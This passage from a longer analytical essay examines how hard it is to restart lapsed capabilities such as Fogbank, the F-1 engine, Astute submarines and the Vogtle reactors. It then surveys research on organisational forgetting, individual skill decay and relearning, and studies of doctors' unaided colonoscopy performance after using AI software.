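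The engineers refurbished and fired the F-1's gas generator, which burns a little of the engine's fuel to drive the pumps that feed the rest. NASA's *Saturn V F-1 Gas Generator Hot-fire Test* (2013) reports a 20-second firing on 10 January 2013, and Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket* reports 11 firings in all. The gas generator produces about 30,000 pounds of thrust, roughly 2 per cent of the whole engine's. The firings showed that a 40-year-old part still worked and that people who had never seen an F-1 fly could run it safely, but they did not test whether anyone could manufacture a new one.

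NASA hadn't set out to do that. It wanted data for designing a more powerful booster, and according to NASA, modern instruments captured measurements nobody had recorded in the 1960s. The tests also gave its younger engineers practice with kerosene and liquid oxygen, a combination they had used less because the Shuttle's main engines burned hydrogen. Seed Daily's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F1 Engine Gas Generator* reports that Pratt and Whitney Rocketdyne, successor to the company that developed the F-1, planned to make a new injector with modern methods and compare its performance with the original's. The injector sprays fuel into the generator. The company proposed an updated F-1 for NASA's next large rocket, but NASA chose solid-fuel boosters, and the engine never went into production.

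The F-1 is therefore only partly a restart. In some ways the engineers came to understand the gas generator better than its makers had, much as the Fogbank team came to understand the impurity. They understood it well enough to design a successor that would have eliminated the hand welding, so nobody minded that the welding skill stayed lost.

### Astute and Vogtle

Britain's submarine yard at Barrow-in-Furness, in north-west England, never closed, but it laid no submarine keels between its last Trident missile submarine in 1993 and HMS Astute in 2001. In between, it finished older boats and built surface ships. Its workforce shrank from about 14,500 in 1990 to fewer than 6,000 by 1995. The gap was longer for designers, who finish their main work on a submarine years before the fitters do. By the time the government ordered the Astute class in 1997, many of the people who had designed the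 previous boats had left or had gone a decade without a comparable task.

*Learning from Experience* (2011), a study of the programme by John Schank and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, found that the Ministry of Defence had made the gap worse by cutting its own technical staff and giving most of the responsibility to a contractor with no experience of designing submarines. The yard was also switching to computer-aided design, which its staff had not yet mastered. BAE Systems, which took over the yard in 1999, eventually brought in experienced people from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. By 2009 the programme was 57 months late, and the first three boats were expected to cost about £1.35 billion more than planned, an overrun of roughly half.

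Astute entered service in 2010. It carries more weapons than the boats it replaced and the Navy considers it quieter, although press reports in 2012 described leaks, corrosion and doubts about its top speed. Construction remained slow even after the yard recovered. The fifth boat, HMS Anson, took almost 11 years from keel to commissioning, longer than Astute itself. The government had deliberately slowed the later boats, partly to keep the yard busy until the next class was ready. It paid extra to avoid a second gap in construction, as the American agency did on a smaller scale at Pantex.

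The American nuclear industry stopped building reactors but kept running about 100 existing ones. Between the late 1970s and 2013, it started no reactor that it later finished. In 2013, workers poured the first concrete for two new reactors that Georgia Power and its partners were adding to the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners had expected the pair to cost about $14 billion and to open in 2016 and 2017. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion. Westinghouse, which designed them, went bankrupt during construction.

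Many of the failures were in ordinary industrial work done to nuclear standards. A factory in Louisiana struggled to make and document large prefabricated sections. In 2021 federal inspectors found that electricians had run safety-related cables too close together, and crews had to redo the work. The reactor vessels came from South Korea because no American supplier could make them. The design was also unfinished when construction began, which would have caused trouble even for an experienced industry.

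Comparing Vogtle with China gives a rough idea of how much the American gap in construction mattered. Chinese builders had not stopped building reactors, and in 2009 they began two pairs of the same Westinghouse design. These also ran years late, and the first took over nine years, against a little over ten for the first at Vogtle. So the new design probably explains much of Vogtle's delay, and the long American gap explains less of it than people often suggest. Wages and regulation differ too much between the two countries for a cost comparison to isolate the effect of lost skill. The clearest sign that American crews were relearning is that the second Vogtle unit went better than the first, according to the US Department of Energy.

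The owners of South Carolina's V.C. Summer plant started two reactors of the same design as Vogtle's at about the same time, but abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Both projects had the same supplier and followed the same gap in reactor construction, so Vogtle was finished and Summer was not largely because Vogtle's owners were willing to keep paying for a costly restart.

### What went first

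| Restart | Gap | What had gone | Cost of recovery | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | 11 years from the last production to the decision to restart | The plant, nearly all the staff and most of the process records | Eight years; $69 million and one year beyond the plan, besides the new plant | Meets the requirements; not proven in a nuclear test |
| F-1 engine | About 40 years from the last flight to the tests | The production line, the builders and their undocumented adjustments; the drawings survived | A small test programme; nobody paid for a new engine | One original part ran again; no new F-1 exists |
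| Astute submarines | Eight years between keels, longer for designers | Over half the yard's workforce and much of the ministry's technical staff | Nearly five years late; about £1.35 billion extra for three boats | More capable, with early defects |
| Vogtle reactors | About 35 years between starts | Experienced construction crews and many suppliers certified for nuclear work | About seven years late; more than double the budget | A newer design, now running |

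The length of the gap is a poor predictor of how hard it was to restart. Fogbank had one of the shortest gaps, and Astute's was even shorter. The F-1 had the longest, but its engineers were attempting much less. What people tried to rebuild and how much of the surrounding organisation had survived seem to matter more, though four cases are too few to separate those influences. Measured rates of forgetting come from many more cases and are a better guide to the effect of time alone.

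A factory can disappear before its workers lose their skills. An idle chemical plant needs guards, inspections and maintenance, which gives its owners a reason to demolish it. The Fogbank building was on its way to decommissioning within four years of production ending, when many of the people who had run it must still have been of working age. After that, the workers would have had nowhere to practise even if someone had kept them on.

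Safety rules also change while production is stopped. Making Fogbank involves a flammable and toxic solvent, and the replacement plant had to meet modern health and safety requirements. Even with complete drawings of the old building, a team would not have been allowed to copy it. The purer product was a similar accident, in which a modern improvement broke an old process.

An industry can lose its suppliers while it is still running. Jonathan Last reported in the Washington Examiner in 2009 that NASA, which was still flying the Space Shuttle, was buying old parts for it on eBay because the companies that had made them no longer existed. The Shuttle's engineers and mechanics had kept their own skills, but they also depended on the skills of component makers, and practice at the launch site could not replace those skills once the factories had closed.

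### Restarts that nobody attempted

These cases are known because somebody wanted the capability back. Governments care about warheads, submarines and power stations, and can spend billions on a late project without giving up. Most lapsed industries have no such customer. If nobody tries to restart them, nobody learns what a restart would have cost, and people may wrongly assume the cost would have been like Fogbank's. Known restarts therefore probably make recovery look more achievable than it usually is.

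Publicity creates the opposite bias, toward restarts that went badly. GAO investigated Fogbank because it had gone wrong, and RAND studied Astute because it was late. A factory that reopened after ten years and had an awkward first month would attract no auditor, and there may be hundreds of these. Nobody has a list of all the industries that stopped, showing which ones tried to restart and how they fared, so it isn't possible to say which bias is larger.

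Some lost skills are also not worth recovering. Last gives the examples of killing and skinning a mastodon, which no living person knows how to do, and programming a computer with punched cards, which few people still can. The F-1's hand welding is another example. Rocket companies now build engines that are more efficient than the F-1, and a rocket with many smaller engines can produce more thrust than the Saturn V. People lost the ability to make F-1s and, for some decades, to launch very heavy rockets, but they regained the second ability by using different engines.

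That is comforting about ordinary technological change, because the people who gave up punched cards learned better ways to program, but it is much less comforting about a handover to AI. If AI systems make a better engine than people ever did, the need for an engine is met, but people gain no new skill to replace the old one and lose the ability to do without the AI.

The F-1 suggests that skills lost to AI would probably not be restored. It was the only one of the four for which the buyer had an acceptable substitute, and the only one that nobody put back into production. The agency that made Fogbank came close to the same decision in 2000, and might have taken it if the models had been better and the Navy less attached to the original. If AI did the work well, almost every human skill would have an acceptable substitute, so someone would have to pay for the restart without needing the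 product, purely to keep the option of doing without AI. Governments occasionally pay to preserve a capability, as with the slowed Astute programme, but in that case the government expected to need the yard within a few years.

### When the neighbouring trades have gone too

Each of the four efforts got help from industries that were still operating. The nuclear agency says it drew on "the commercial sector" to solve the Fogbank problem. The engineers at Marshall had working test stands, suppliers of rocket fuel and a contractor descended from the F-1's manufacturer. Barrow could hire from an American yard that had kept building submarines, and Vogtle could buy reactor vessels from Korea. At its peak the Vogtle site employed more than 9,000 people. Most had already learned to weld, pour concrete or run cable on other kinds of project, so they had to learn nuclear standards but not their trades.

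Suppose a general handover to AI had also reduced the number of people in those trades. Ten industries want to restart at once, each needing 500 experienced welders, in a country that has only 1,000 left. If every welder, including the new ones, could train two others every five years, there would be 3,000 after five years and 9,000 after ten. The tenth industry would therefore wait a decade for its welders. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that every welder has enough pupils and spends no time welding. If the country had 50,000 welders, as a large industrial country might have now, all ten industries could start hiring immediately.

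The delays would also add up, one after another. Before the Fogbank team could look for the impurity, people who already knew how had to build the plant, train its operators and calibrate its instruments. If those people had needed to relearn their own trades first, the eight years would have been only the last stage. Britain could turn to an American yard because the two countries had not stopped building at the same time. Such help would not be available if the same AI systems had spread everywhere.

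People taking work back from AI could avoid some of the costs that Y-12 and Vogtle faced. When an industry shuts down, its suppliers close too. If AI takes over the industry instead, steel, solvents and instruments stay on sale, and people starting again could buy them without first rebuilding the factories that make them.

But those materials would suit the machines, because AI-run factories would have gone on changing their inputs for years with no reason to keep them compatible with methods that people no longer used. People reviving a trade from its last human manual would then face the same problem as the Fogbank team, which followed a correct recipe with ingredients that had become too pure.

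## How fast people and organisations forget

Fogbank production took eight years to restart after an 11-year gap, but we can't tell from one case how much of that time was due to the gap. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of time by studying factories that made the same product repeatedly while output rose and fell. Psychologists have taught volunteers a skill, kept them from practising it, and tested them again weeks or months later. Some of these studies found large losses within a year. There is much less evidence about losses over decades, which is how long a hiatus might last.

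### The learning curve with forgetting added

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright pointed out that aircraft factories needed about 20 per cent less labour per plane each time they doubled the number they had built. If the first plane takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth about 51,000. Economists call this a learning curve and write it as

L = A × E⁻ᵇ

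where L is the labour for the next unit, A is the labour for the first, E is the factory's experience and b sets how steep the curve is. For a saving of 20 per cent per doubling, b is about 0.32.

In Wright's version, E is simply the number of units the factory has ever made. A plane from thirty years ago adds as much to it as one from last month, even though the people who built the older plane have probably retired. To allow for organisational forgetting, the decline of an organisation's production experience when output slows or stops, economists let E shrink. Each month the factory keeps a fraction r of its experience and adds whatever it has just made:

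E next month = r × E this month + units made this month

Suppose a factory on a 20 per cent curve keeps 95 per cent of its experience each month, and then stops production. After a year it has 0.95¹², or 54 per cent, of its experience left, and the first unit after the restart takes about 22 per cent more labour than the last one before the stop. After three years it has 16 per cent left, and the first unit takes about 81 per cent more. The extra labour is smaller than the loss of experience might suggest because halving experience undoes only one of the many doublings the factory had been through.

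The formula also limits how much experience a factory can build up. At steady output, the stock levels off at monthly output divided by (1 − r), which is 20 months' worth if r is 0.95. It gets within 5 per cent of that level in about five years, and another century of production would add almost nothing. If the formula is right, a trade with a long history loses experience as fast as a young one.

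In the same model, a factory recovers fairly quickly if it can go straight back to its old output. It regains half of the lost experience in about 13 months, however long the stop was. After a three-year stop, labour per unit would by then be within 20 per cent of the old level. A real factory would rarely reach its old output at once, because it would first have to hire people, find suppliers and make things that customers would accept.

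A society that wanted to keep a reserve of skilled people could pay for a small workshop making a twentieth of the old output. The workshop's experience would settle at a twentieth of the old level, and each piece would take about 2.6 times as much labour as before. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the formula is based on the workshop's total output, not on how much each person practises. Two glassblowers working full time may be as good as any of the forty who made the old output.

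### Shipyards and an airliner

During the Second World War, American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of one standard design. Researchers have often used the yards to study learning because so many of them made the same thing. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, used the yards' records to test whether the learning lasted. They concluded that knowledge gained through production fades rapidly, so total output greatly overstates how much of it remains. By one of their estimates, a yard kept about 75 per cent of its experience from one month to the next, which would leave about 3 per cent of it after a year.

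In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist Lanier Benkard then studied a factory where output had varied much more. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar wide-body airliners between 1970 and 1984, making as few as 4 in one year and as many as 42 in another. The company gave Benkard the labour hours for each plane. The early planes followed an ordinary learning curve, and the 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. After that the hours rose, and they peaked again at the 181st plane, finished in March 1980.

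Benkard checked several other explanations for the rise in hours per plane. Machinists went on strike for the last three months of 1977, but Lockheed was building few planes at the time, and the second peak in hours came more than two years later. If the company had kept idle workers on its payroll, hours per plane should have been highest when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was also near a peak. An ordinary learning curve fitted the first 112 planes well but fitted the full run badly. Adding one parameter that let experience fade accounted for roughly four-fifths of the variation that the ordinary curve had left unexplained.

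Part of the rise came from a shorter version of the plane, which Lockheed introduced in 1978. Benkard estimated that experience on one version was worth only about 70 per cent as much on the other, so the first plane of the new type needed about 25 per cent more labour. Allowing for this raised his estimate of r from about 0.95 to 0.96, which leaves 61 per cent of experience after a year. He treats the 70 per cent as an upper limit on what would carry over to a completely different aircraft. This suggests that skill in one trade may be a poor substitute for skill in another, but "experience" here means familiarity with one assembly line, and a worker who moves to another line keeps general skills such as riveting.

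In this case, the company may have "forgotten" because workers left or changed jobs, even if none of them forgot anything. When orders fell, Lockheed laid people off, and it often couldn't get the same people back. Under the union contract, senior workers could also move into better jobs or displace junior ones, and a single vacancy could set off as many as ten moves. When a riveter changed jobs, the company had to train somebody else to do the old one. Individual workers may also have grown rusty, since some assemblies took up to four weeks and a worker might repeat a task only a dozen times a year. Benkard could not separate these effects. He thinks a company could slow the loss by avoiding layoffs or arranging in advance to rehire people.

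### Why the estimates differ so much

The economist Peter Thompson used records from the US National Archives to reexamine how much the wartime shipyards had learned. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) found that at Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker had risen along with the amount of equipment, while quality had fallen. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew. In the published version, Thompson (2001) confirmed that estimates of learning change when they include better data on equipment, and that the yards had gained some of their speed by building lower-quality ships.

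Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, compiled new data from the archives and allowed for changes in the mix of ships each yard was making. The rates of forgetting he found were much smaller than earlier estimates and "may well be zero."

A yard that moves from a simple ship to a complicated one needs more hours per ship, and an economist who doesn't know about the change may attribute the increase to forgetting. Changes in quality and equipment can mislead in the same way. If a yard rushes its early ships and takes more care with later ones, the extra hours look like lost skill. Benkard made a similar correction for the new TriStar, which changed his result only a little, whereas Thompson's better data removed most or all of the forgetting effect.

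Forgetting is also hard to detect when production is steady, because a factory that learns quickly and forgets a little produces almost the same figures as one that learns more slowly and forgets nothing. According to Benkard, a 20 per cent learning rate with no forgetting may be impossible to tell from a 25 per cent rate with 5 per cent forgetting. Economists can tell the two apart only when output rises and falls. TriStar output did so for reasons unrelated to skill, mainly the turmoil in air travel in the 1970s.

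The table applies the different monthly rates to the same 20 per cent learning curve.

| Share of experience kept each month | Source | After a one-year stop | After a three-year stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | One estimate by Argote and colleagues for shipyards | 3% left; 3 times the labour | Almost none left; 28 times the labour |
| 0.95 | Illustration above | 54% left; 22% more labour | 16% left; 81% more labour |
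| 0.96 | Benkard, for the TriStar | 61% left; 17% more labour | 23% left; 60% more labour |
| 1.00 | The low end for Thompson, for shipyards | All left; no extra labour | All left; no extra labour |

The steepness of the learning curve matters as much as the rate of forgetting. Benkard estimated that the labour needed to build a TriStar fell by 36 per cent for each doubling of experience. On that curve, at his estimated rate of forgetting, a one-year stop would raise labour by about 36 per cent, and a three-year stop would multiply it by 2.5. A stop therefore raises labour most in work that takes long practice to do well, even if experience fades no faster there than elsewhere.

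Benkard's estimate is the most useful of these for judging what happens when there is less work, because he had labour hours for individual planes and could rule out several rival explanations. But it comes from one product at one company with an unusual labour contract. Benkard doubts that forgetting matters in every industry where people learn by doing. When he wrote, researchers had documented it only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, all of which are labour-intensive and have high staff turnover. Thompson's result has since cast doubt on the evidence from ships.

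None of these studies followed a complete stop that lasted for years, and the formula can't be right over long periods. On Benkard's figures, a ten-year stop would multiply the labour needed for a TriStar by about 22. The first plane took only about six times as much labour as the best one, so after the stop Lockheed would need nearly four times as much labour as it did for its first plane, despite having the drawings, the tools and a finished example to copy. Experience must fade more slowly as time goes on, or stop fading at some level above zero, but nobody has measured that level. The monthly rates are a reasonable guide to stops of a year or two, but are of very little use for a stop that lasts a generation.

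### How long individuals keep a skill

If a factory stops for only a few months and keeps its staff, any loss of skill must come mainly from workers forgetting. Psychologists usually report such losses as an effect size, the change in average performance divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A loss of one standard deviation would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 16th percentile of its scores at the end of training.

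*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from earlier experiments. Average losses were about zero within a day of training and 1.27 standard deviations after more than a year, but they did not rise steadily in between. People had lost 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days but only 0.65 after one to three months. The figure for more than a year came from three results, while half of all the results measured losses a week or less after training. The experiments also tested very different tasks, from memorising nonsense syllables to flying by instruments, so average losses after a short gap could be large simply because the tasks tested were easy to forget.

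Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, tested that suspicion by looking only at studies published before 1999 in which people had to perform a physical action. In those studies, accuracy fell by only 0.13 standard deviations in the first week, and by 2.51 after more than a year. Tatel and Ackerman (2025) expanded this work in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, which covers 1,344 results from 457 reports. They found that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, while speed and mixed measures of speed and accuracy each fell by 0.06. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about six and a half months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

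Tatel's dissertation turns almost the same data into predicted losses, in standard deviations:

| What the test measured | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 2.12 |
| Speed | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.66 |
| A mixture of both | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.07 |

The last column is the least reliable. The dissertation's data covered 493 gaps in practice, of which 29 were longer than six months and 14 were longer than a year. Tatel left out two studies with gaps of five and ten years because they would have distorted the trend. He used a straight line partly because the curves that fitted the accuracy data better implied that people sometimes improved without practice, which made no sense. But a straight line implies that people lose everything they learned within one to two and a half years and then keep getting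 worse.

Results also varied widely between studies with similar gaps. The length of the gap explained only about 14 per cent of the variation for accuracy and 5 per cent for speed. The four industrial restarts suggest the same, though from far fewer cases. How well people initially learned a skill probably explains some of the rest. Arthur and colleagues report that reviewers of this research regard overlearning (continuing to practise after reaching the required standard) as the most important influence on how well a skill lasts, but they could not confirm this because most of the experiments they collected had not varied it.

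This makes the numbers hard to apply to experts. Many of the volunteers had practised for hours or days, while a master glassblower has practised for decades. People with little training do seem to lose skills as fast as the table suggests. Tatel cites a study in which only 5 per cent of medical students could pass a first aid and basic life support test two years after qualifying in those skills. Nobody has taken a large group of masters away from their work for five years to measure how much skill they lost.

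Trainees lose half of their gain in speed in 13 months, whereas Lockheed, on Benkard's figures, would have had to stop production for about four years to lose half of its improvement. At Benkard's rate Lockheed would lose half of its experience in 17 months, but that shouldn't be compared with the trainees' 13 months because it is a much less serious loss. Losing half of its experience meant about 55 per cent more labour per plane, while losing half of its improvement would have meant about 3.5 times the labour. The factory's improvement seems to last longer than the trainees', probably because its workers were better trained and some of what it had learned was in its tools and procedures.

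### Hands and heads

*Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (Bailey, 1989) distinguishes tasks of continuous control, such as cycling, from procedural tasks, such as operating a computer, where a person has to remember what comes next. Forgetting may be negligible for continuous-control tasks and considerable for procedural ones. Bailey paid people to learn to assemble and dismantle a mechanical device, then had them return after breaks of up to 114 days. How much they forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away, but not on how fast they had learned.

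Arthur and colleagues found that skill at continuous tasks declined by 1.04 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.71 for fixed sequences with a clear beginning and end, such as a pre-flight check. They had expected continuous tasks to hold up better, as earlier reviews had agreed. Their result is weak evidence against the older view, because the comparison combined gaps of every length and tasks of every kind. The difference was larger between physical tasks, which declined by 0.75, and cognitive tasks such as solving problems and making decisions, which declined by 1.15. Speed declined by 0.32 and accuracy by 1.00, so people who come back to a task may work at close to their old pace but make more mistakes.

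Airline pilots are experts, but many rarely fly by hand for long because autopilots and flight computers have done most of the flying on long routes for decades. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. The pilots' control of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments were rusty but mostly sound, although they reported practising little. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the mental tasks of flying by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

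The pilots' results fit the difference between physical and cognitive tasks that Arthur and colleagues found, but the study involved few pilots, all on one type of aircraft. Nobody had tested them before they came to depend on automation, so some of the weakness may have been there from the start. They were also still working as pilots, and took off, landed and watched the instruments on every trip. The researchers suggested that cognitive skill might depend on how closely pilots follow the flight while the automation is flying. If AI systems took over a job completely, the people who used to do it would no longer be following the work at all.

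This pattern fits Collins's distinction between knowledge in the body and knowledge that belongs to a society's practice. A glassblower who returned after ten years might regain her manual skill within weeks but find it harder to recover the judgement she had shared with colleagues and customers about which pieces to scrap. AI tends to take over judgement along with routine work. In the colonoscopy studies, for example, software looks for growths that the doctor would otherwise have to spot.

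Skill loss also depends on the surroundings. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.94 standard deviations when people returned to the same room and procedure, and 2.07 when either had changed, though only four results came from changed conditions. Everyone returning to a workshop that AI had rebuilt to suit its machines would face changed conditions.

### Relearning is faster than learning

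A person who does badly on a first attempt at a skill after a long gap may still have some of it. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found a way to measure what remained, using himself as the subject. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake, waited, and timed how long he needed to learn them again. Psychologists call the share of the original learning time saved the second time "savings". If someone needs ten hours to learn a task and four hours to relearn it, the savings are 60 per cent, even if she couldn't do any of the task at the start of the second attempt.

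When Ebbinghaus relearned lists of nonsense syllables, he saved about 58 per cent of the original learning time after 20 minutes and about 21 per cent after a month. His savings fell steeply at first and then levelled off, a pattern that *100 Years of Forgetting* (Rubin and Wenzel, 1996) calls the classic shape. Nonsense syllables are among the hardest things to remember, so most practical skills should last longer.

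Tatel describes several early studies of typing and juggling. After a long break, people in these studies usually did worse at first than they had at the end of training, but they regained the skill in less time than they had taken to learn it. In 1906 Edgar Swift reported teaching himself to type over 50 days, stopping for just over two years, and then practising again for 11 days. He also taught two people to keep two balls in the air with one hand and tested one of them again six years later. Another investigator, Hill, learned to type over five months of daily practice and tested himself 25 years later, and again after 50 years, when he was over 80.

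These experiments had one or two subjects each, often the investigators, who wanted the experiments to work. They are still almost the only studies that cover the length of time a handover to AI might last. Most later experiments stop within months. Tatel and Ackerman point out that many also average people's scores over several attempts, which mixes remembering with relearning. If volunteers improve quickly during the test, the average overstates how much they remembered on the first attempt.

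When deciding whether a capability is recoverable, savings (how much faster people relearn a skill than they first learned it) are often more useful to know than the first score after a break. A surgeon who has lost half her accuracy but can regain it in two weeks is in a much better position than one who has lost a quarter and needs a year. Measured rates of decline can make a loss look more serious than it is, because they show how people perform on the day they come back. In an emergency, though, first-day performance may be all that matters, because a pilot whose flight computer fails over the Atlantic has no time to practise.

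The learning-curve formula assumes that a factory that has fallen back to a certain level of experience improves at the same speed as one reaching that level for the first time. That may be reasonable if the factory restarts with new staff, since they have nothing to relearn. If it could rehire its former workers, it should recover faster than the formula implies. Lockheed often couldn't rehire them, which may partly explain why the formula fits its record so well. Formal models of recovery treat the speed of relearning as a separate quantity.

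People who once had a skill can relearn it faster than beginners can learn it, but their children don't inherit this advantage. Suppose a trade employs equal numbers of people at every age from 25 to 64, AI takes over the work in a single year, and recruitment stops. Suppose also that a beginner needs ten years of training, while a former worker needs four to get back to her old standard. If the country restores the trade to its old size after ten years, three-quarters of the old workforce is still under 65, and if they all return, the average training time is five and a half years. The average rises to seven years if the country waits 20 years, eight and a half if it waits 30, and the full ten if it waits 40, when everyone who ever did the job is at least 65.

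The example is optimistic because it assumes that every former worker is willing to come back and that savings don't shrink with time, and it leaves out the teachers that beginners would need. It also assumes that everyone in the trade was fully skilled when the work stopped. If AI had already been doing part of the job for ten years, the youngest workers might never have learned that part, so they would have no savings on it. Because they would also live longest, the period of easy relearning could end well before the last former worker retired.

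## What happens when AI is taken away

In most of the forgetting experiments, volunteers stopped practising completely. People who use AI at work usually still do part of the job themselves, so their skills may fade more slowly or in a different way. To find out, researchers have to test how well people do the job when the AI is taken away.

Researchers need a different comparison for each type of loss. To detect deskilling, they need to know how well someone worked before the AI arrived. Never-skilling, the failure to learn a skill in the first place, involves no fall from an earlier level. A student who copies answers from a chatbot may know slightly more after the lesson than before it, so her loss shows only in comparison with a similar student who did the exercises herself. Reports about AI often call both deskilling, but only people who once had the skill have a head start in relearning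 it.

### Doctors who found fewer growths

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later. Some hospitals now use software that marks possible growths on the camera picture.

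Four Polish centres introduced this software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares how 19 doctors performed without the software in roughly the three months before it arrived and on the off days in the three months after. The comparison leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were getting used to the software.

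Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After it arrived, they found them in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent) when working without it, a fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience, so any loss of skill here is deskilling rather than a failure to learn.

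But this was an observational study, and no group of doctors went without the software over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The median age of the patients seen without the software fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate. More of them were men and more had sedation, which Budzyń and colleagues say would normally raise it. After they adjusted for age, sex and the presence of alarming symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower than before. They could not adjust for everything, because they did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come.

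The results with the software on make this problem look more serious. Doctors using it found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3 per cent), below the 28.4 per cent they had managed before anyone had the software. A trial of the same product had found a relative increase of about 20 per cent, so the assisted doctors should have beaten the old rate if patients in both periods were equally likely to have adenomas. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. Their data fit either explanation.

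Chance may also have enlarged the fall. The rate fell by 12 percentage points at the centre where it started highest, at 39.7 per cent, and by much less at the two centres where it started at about 22 per cent. As the researchers acknowledge, an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months, with or without new software.

### Lost skill or a change of habit

Even if the fall was real, lack of practice is unlikely to have cut the detection rate of doctors with decades of experience by a fifth. In the second period they still did 648 examinations without the software, only 18 per cent fewer than before. A change in how they looked at the screen is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. If doctors get used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, they may keep waiting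 when it is off. Doctors could probably correct a habit faster than they could rebuild a lost skill, but nobody tested whether the Polish doctors did.

In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that the doctors' skill might have shifted to other parts of the task. When a tool reliably does one part, people practise that part less and focus more on others, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities needed when the software fails. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular work with it switched off.

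The Polish figures are compatible with this. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous type, was almost identical in the two periods, and the doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to show that the doctors had become better at anything else. Skill reallocation may suit a hospital that intends to keep the software, but people who want to do without it still need someone who can find the growths.

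Two other correspondents, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, worried that the loss was larger than it looked because the detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas and take more effort to spot. They also feared that trainees who learned with the software would never develop the way of searching that good doctors have. This is called never-skilling, and a study of 19 experienced doctors could not detect it. In the reply printed after van de Sande and colleagues' letter, three of the Polish study's researchers agreed that both possibilities needed testing. They called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect was real.

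### Norwegian doctors after the software had gone

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Each aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each phase. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. This measure needs no laboratory test but is less well established than the adenoma rate.

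| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. On the raw figures they kept part of the improvement, but the three who had found polyps least often at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, almost none of the improvement remained. The patients in the last phase were also older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and doctors found polyps more often in older patients and in those without the disease. The experienced doctors hardly changed. Pedersen and colleagues had expected both groups to learn something lasting from the software. They found neither a lasting gain nor a loss, and they suggest that the Polish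 effect may disappear once the software is gone.

That is possible, but their study can't show it. They did not measure how well the doctors worked without the software during the months when they were using it, so nobody knows whether there was a loss to recover from. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the software, and some of the 13 found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who paid little attention to the software are unlikely to have become dependent on it.

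The finding of "no significant change" is also less reassuring than it sounds. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so it includes a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. One of the inexperienced doctors did only 14 examinations in the last phase. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36 to 28 per cent while another's rose from 14 to 28, probably more because of small samples than because either doctor's skill changed.

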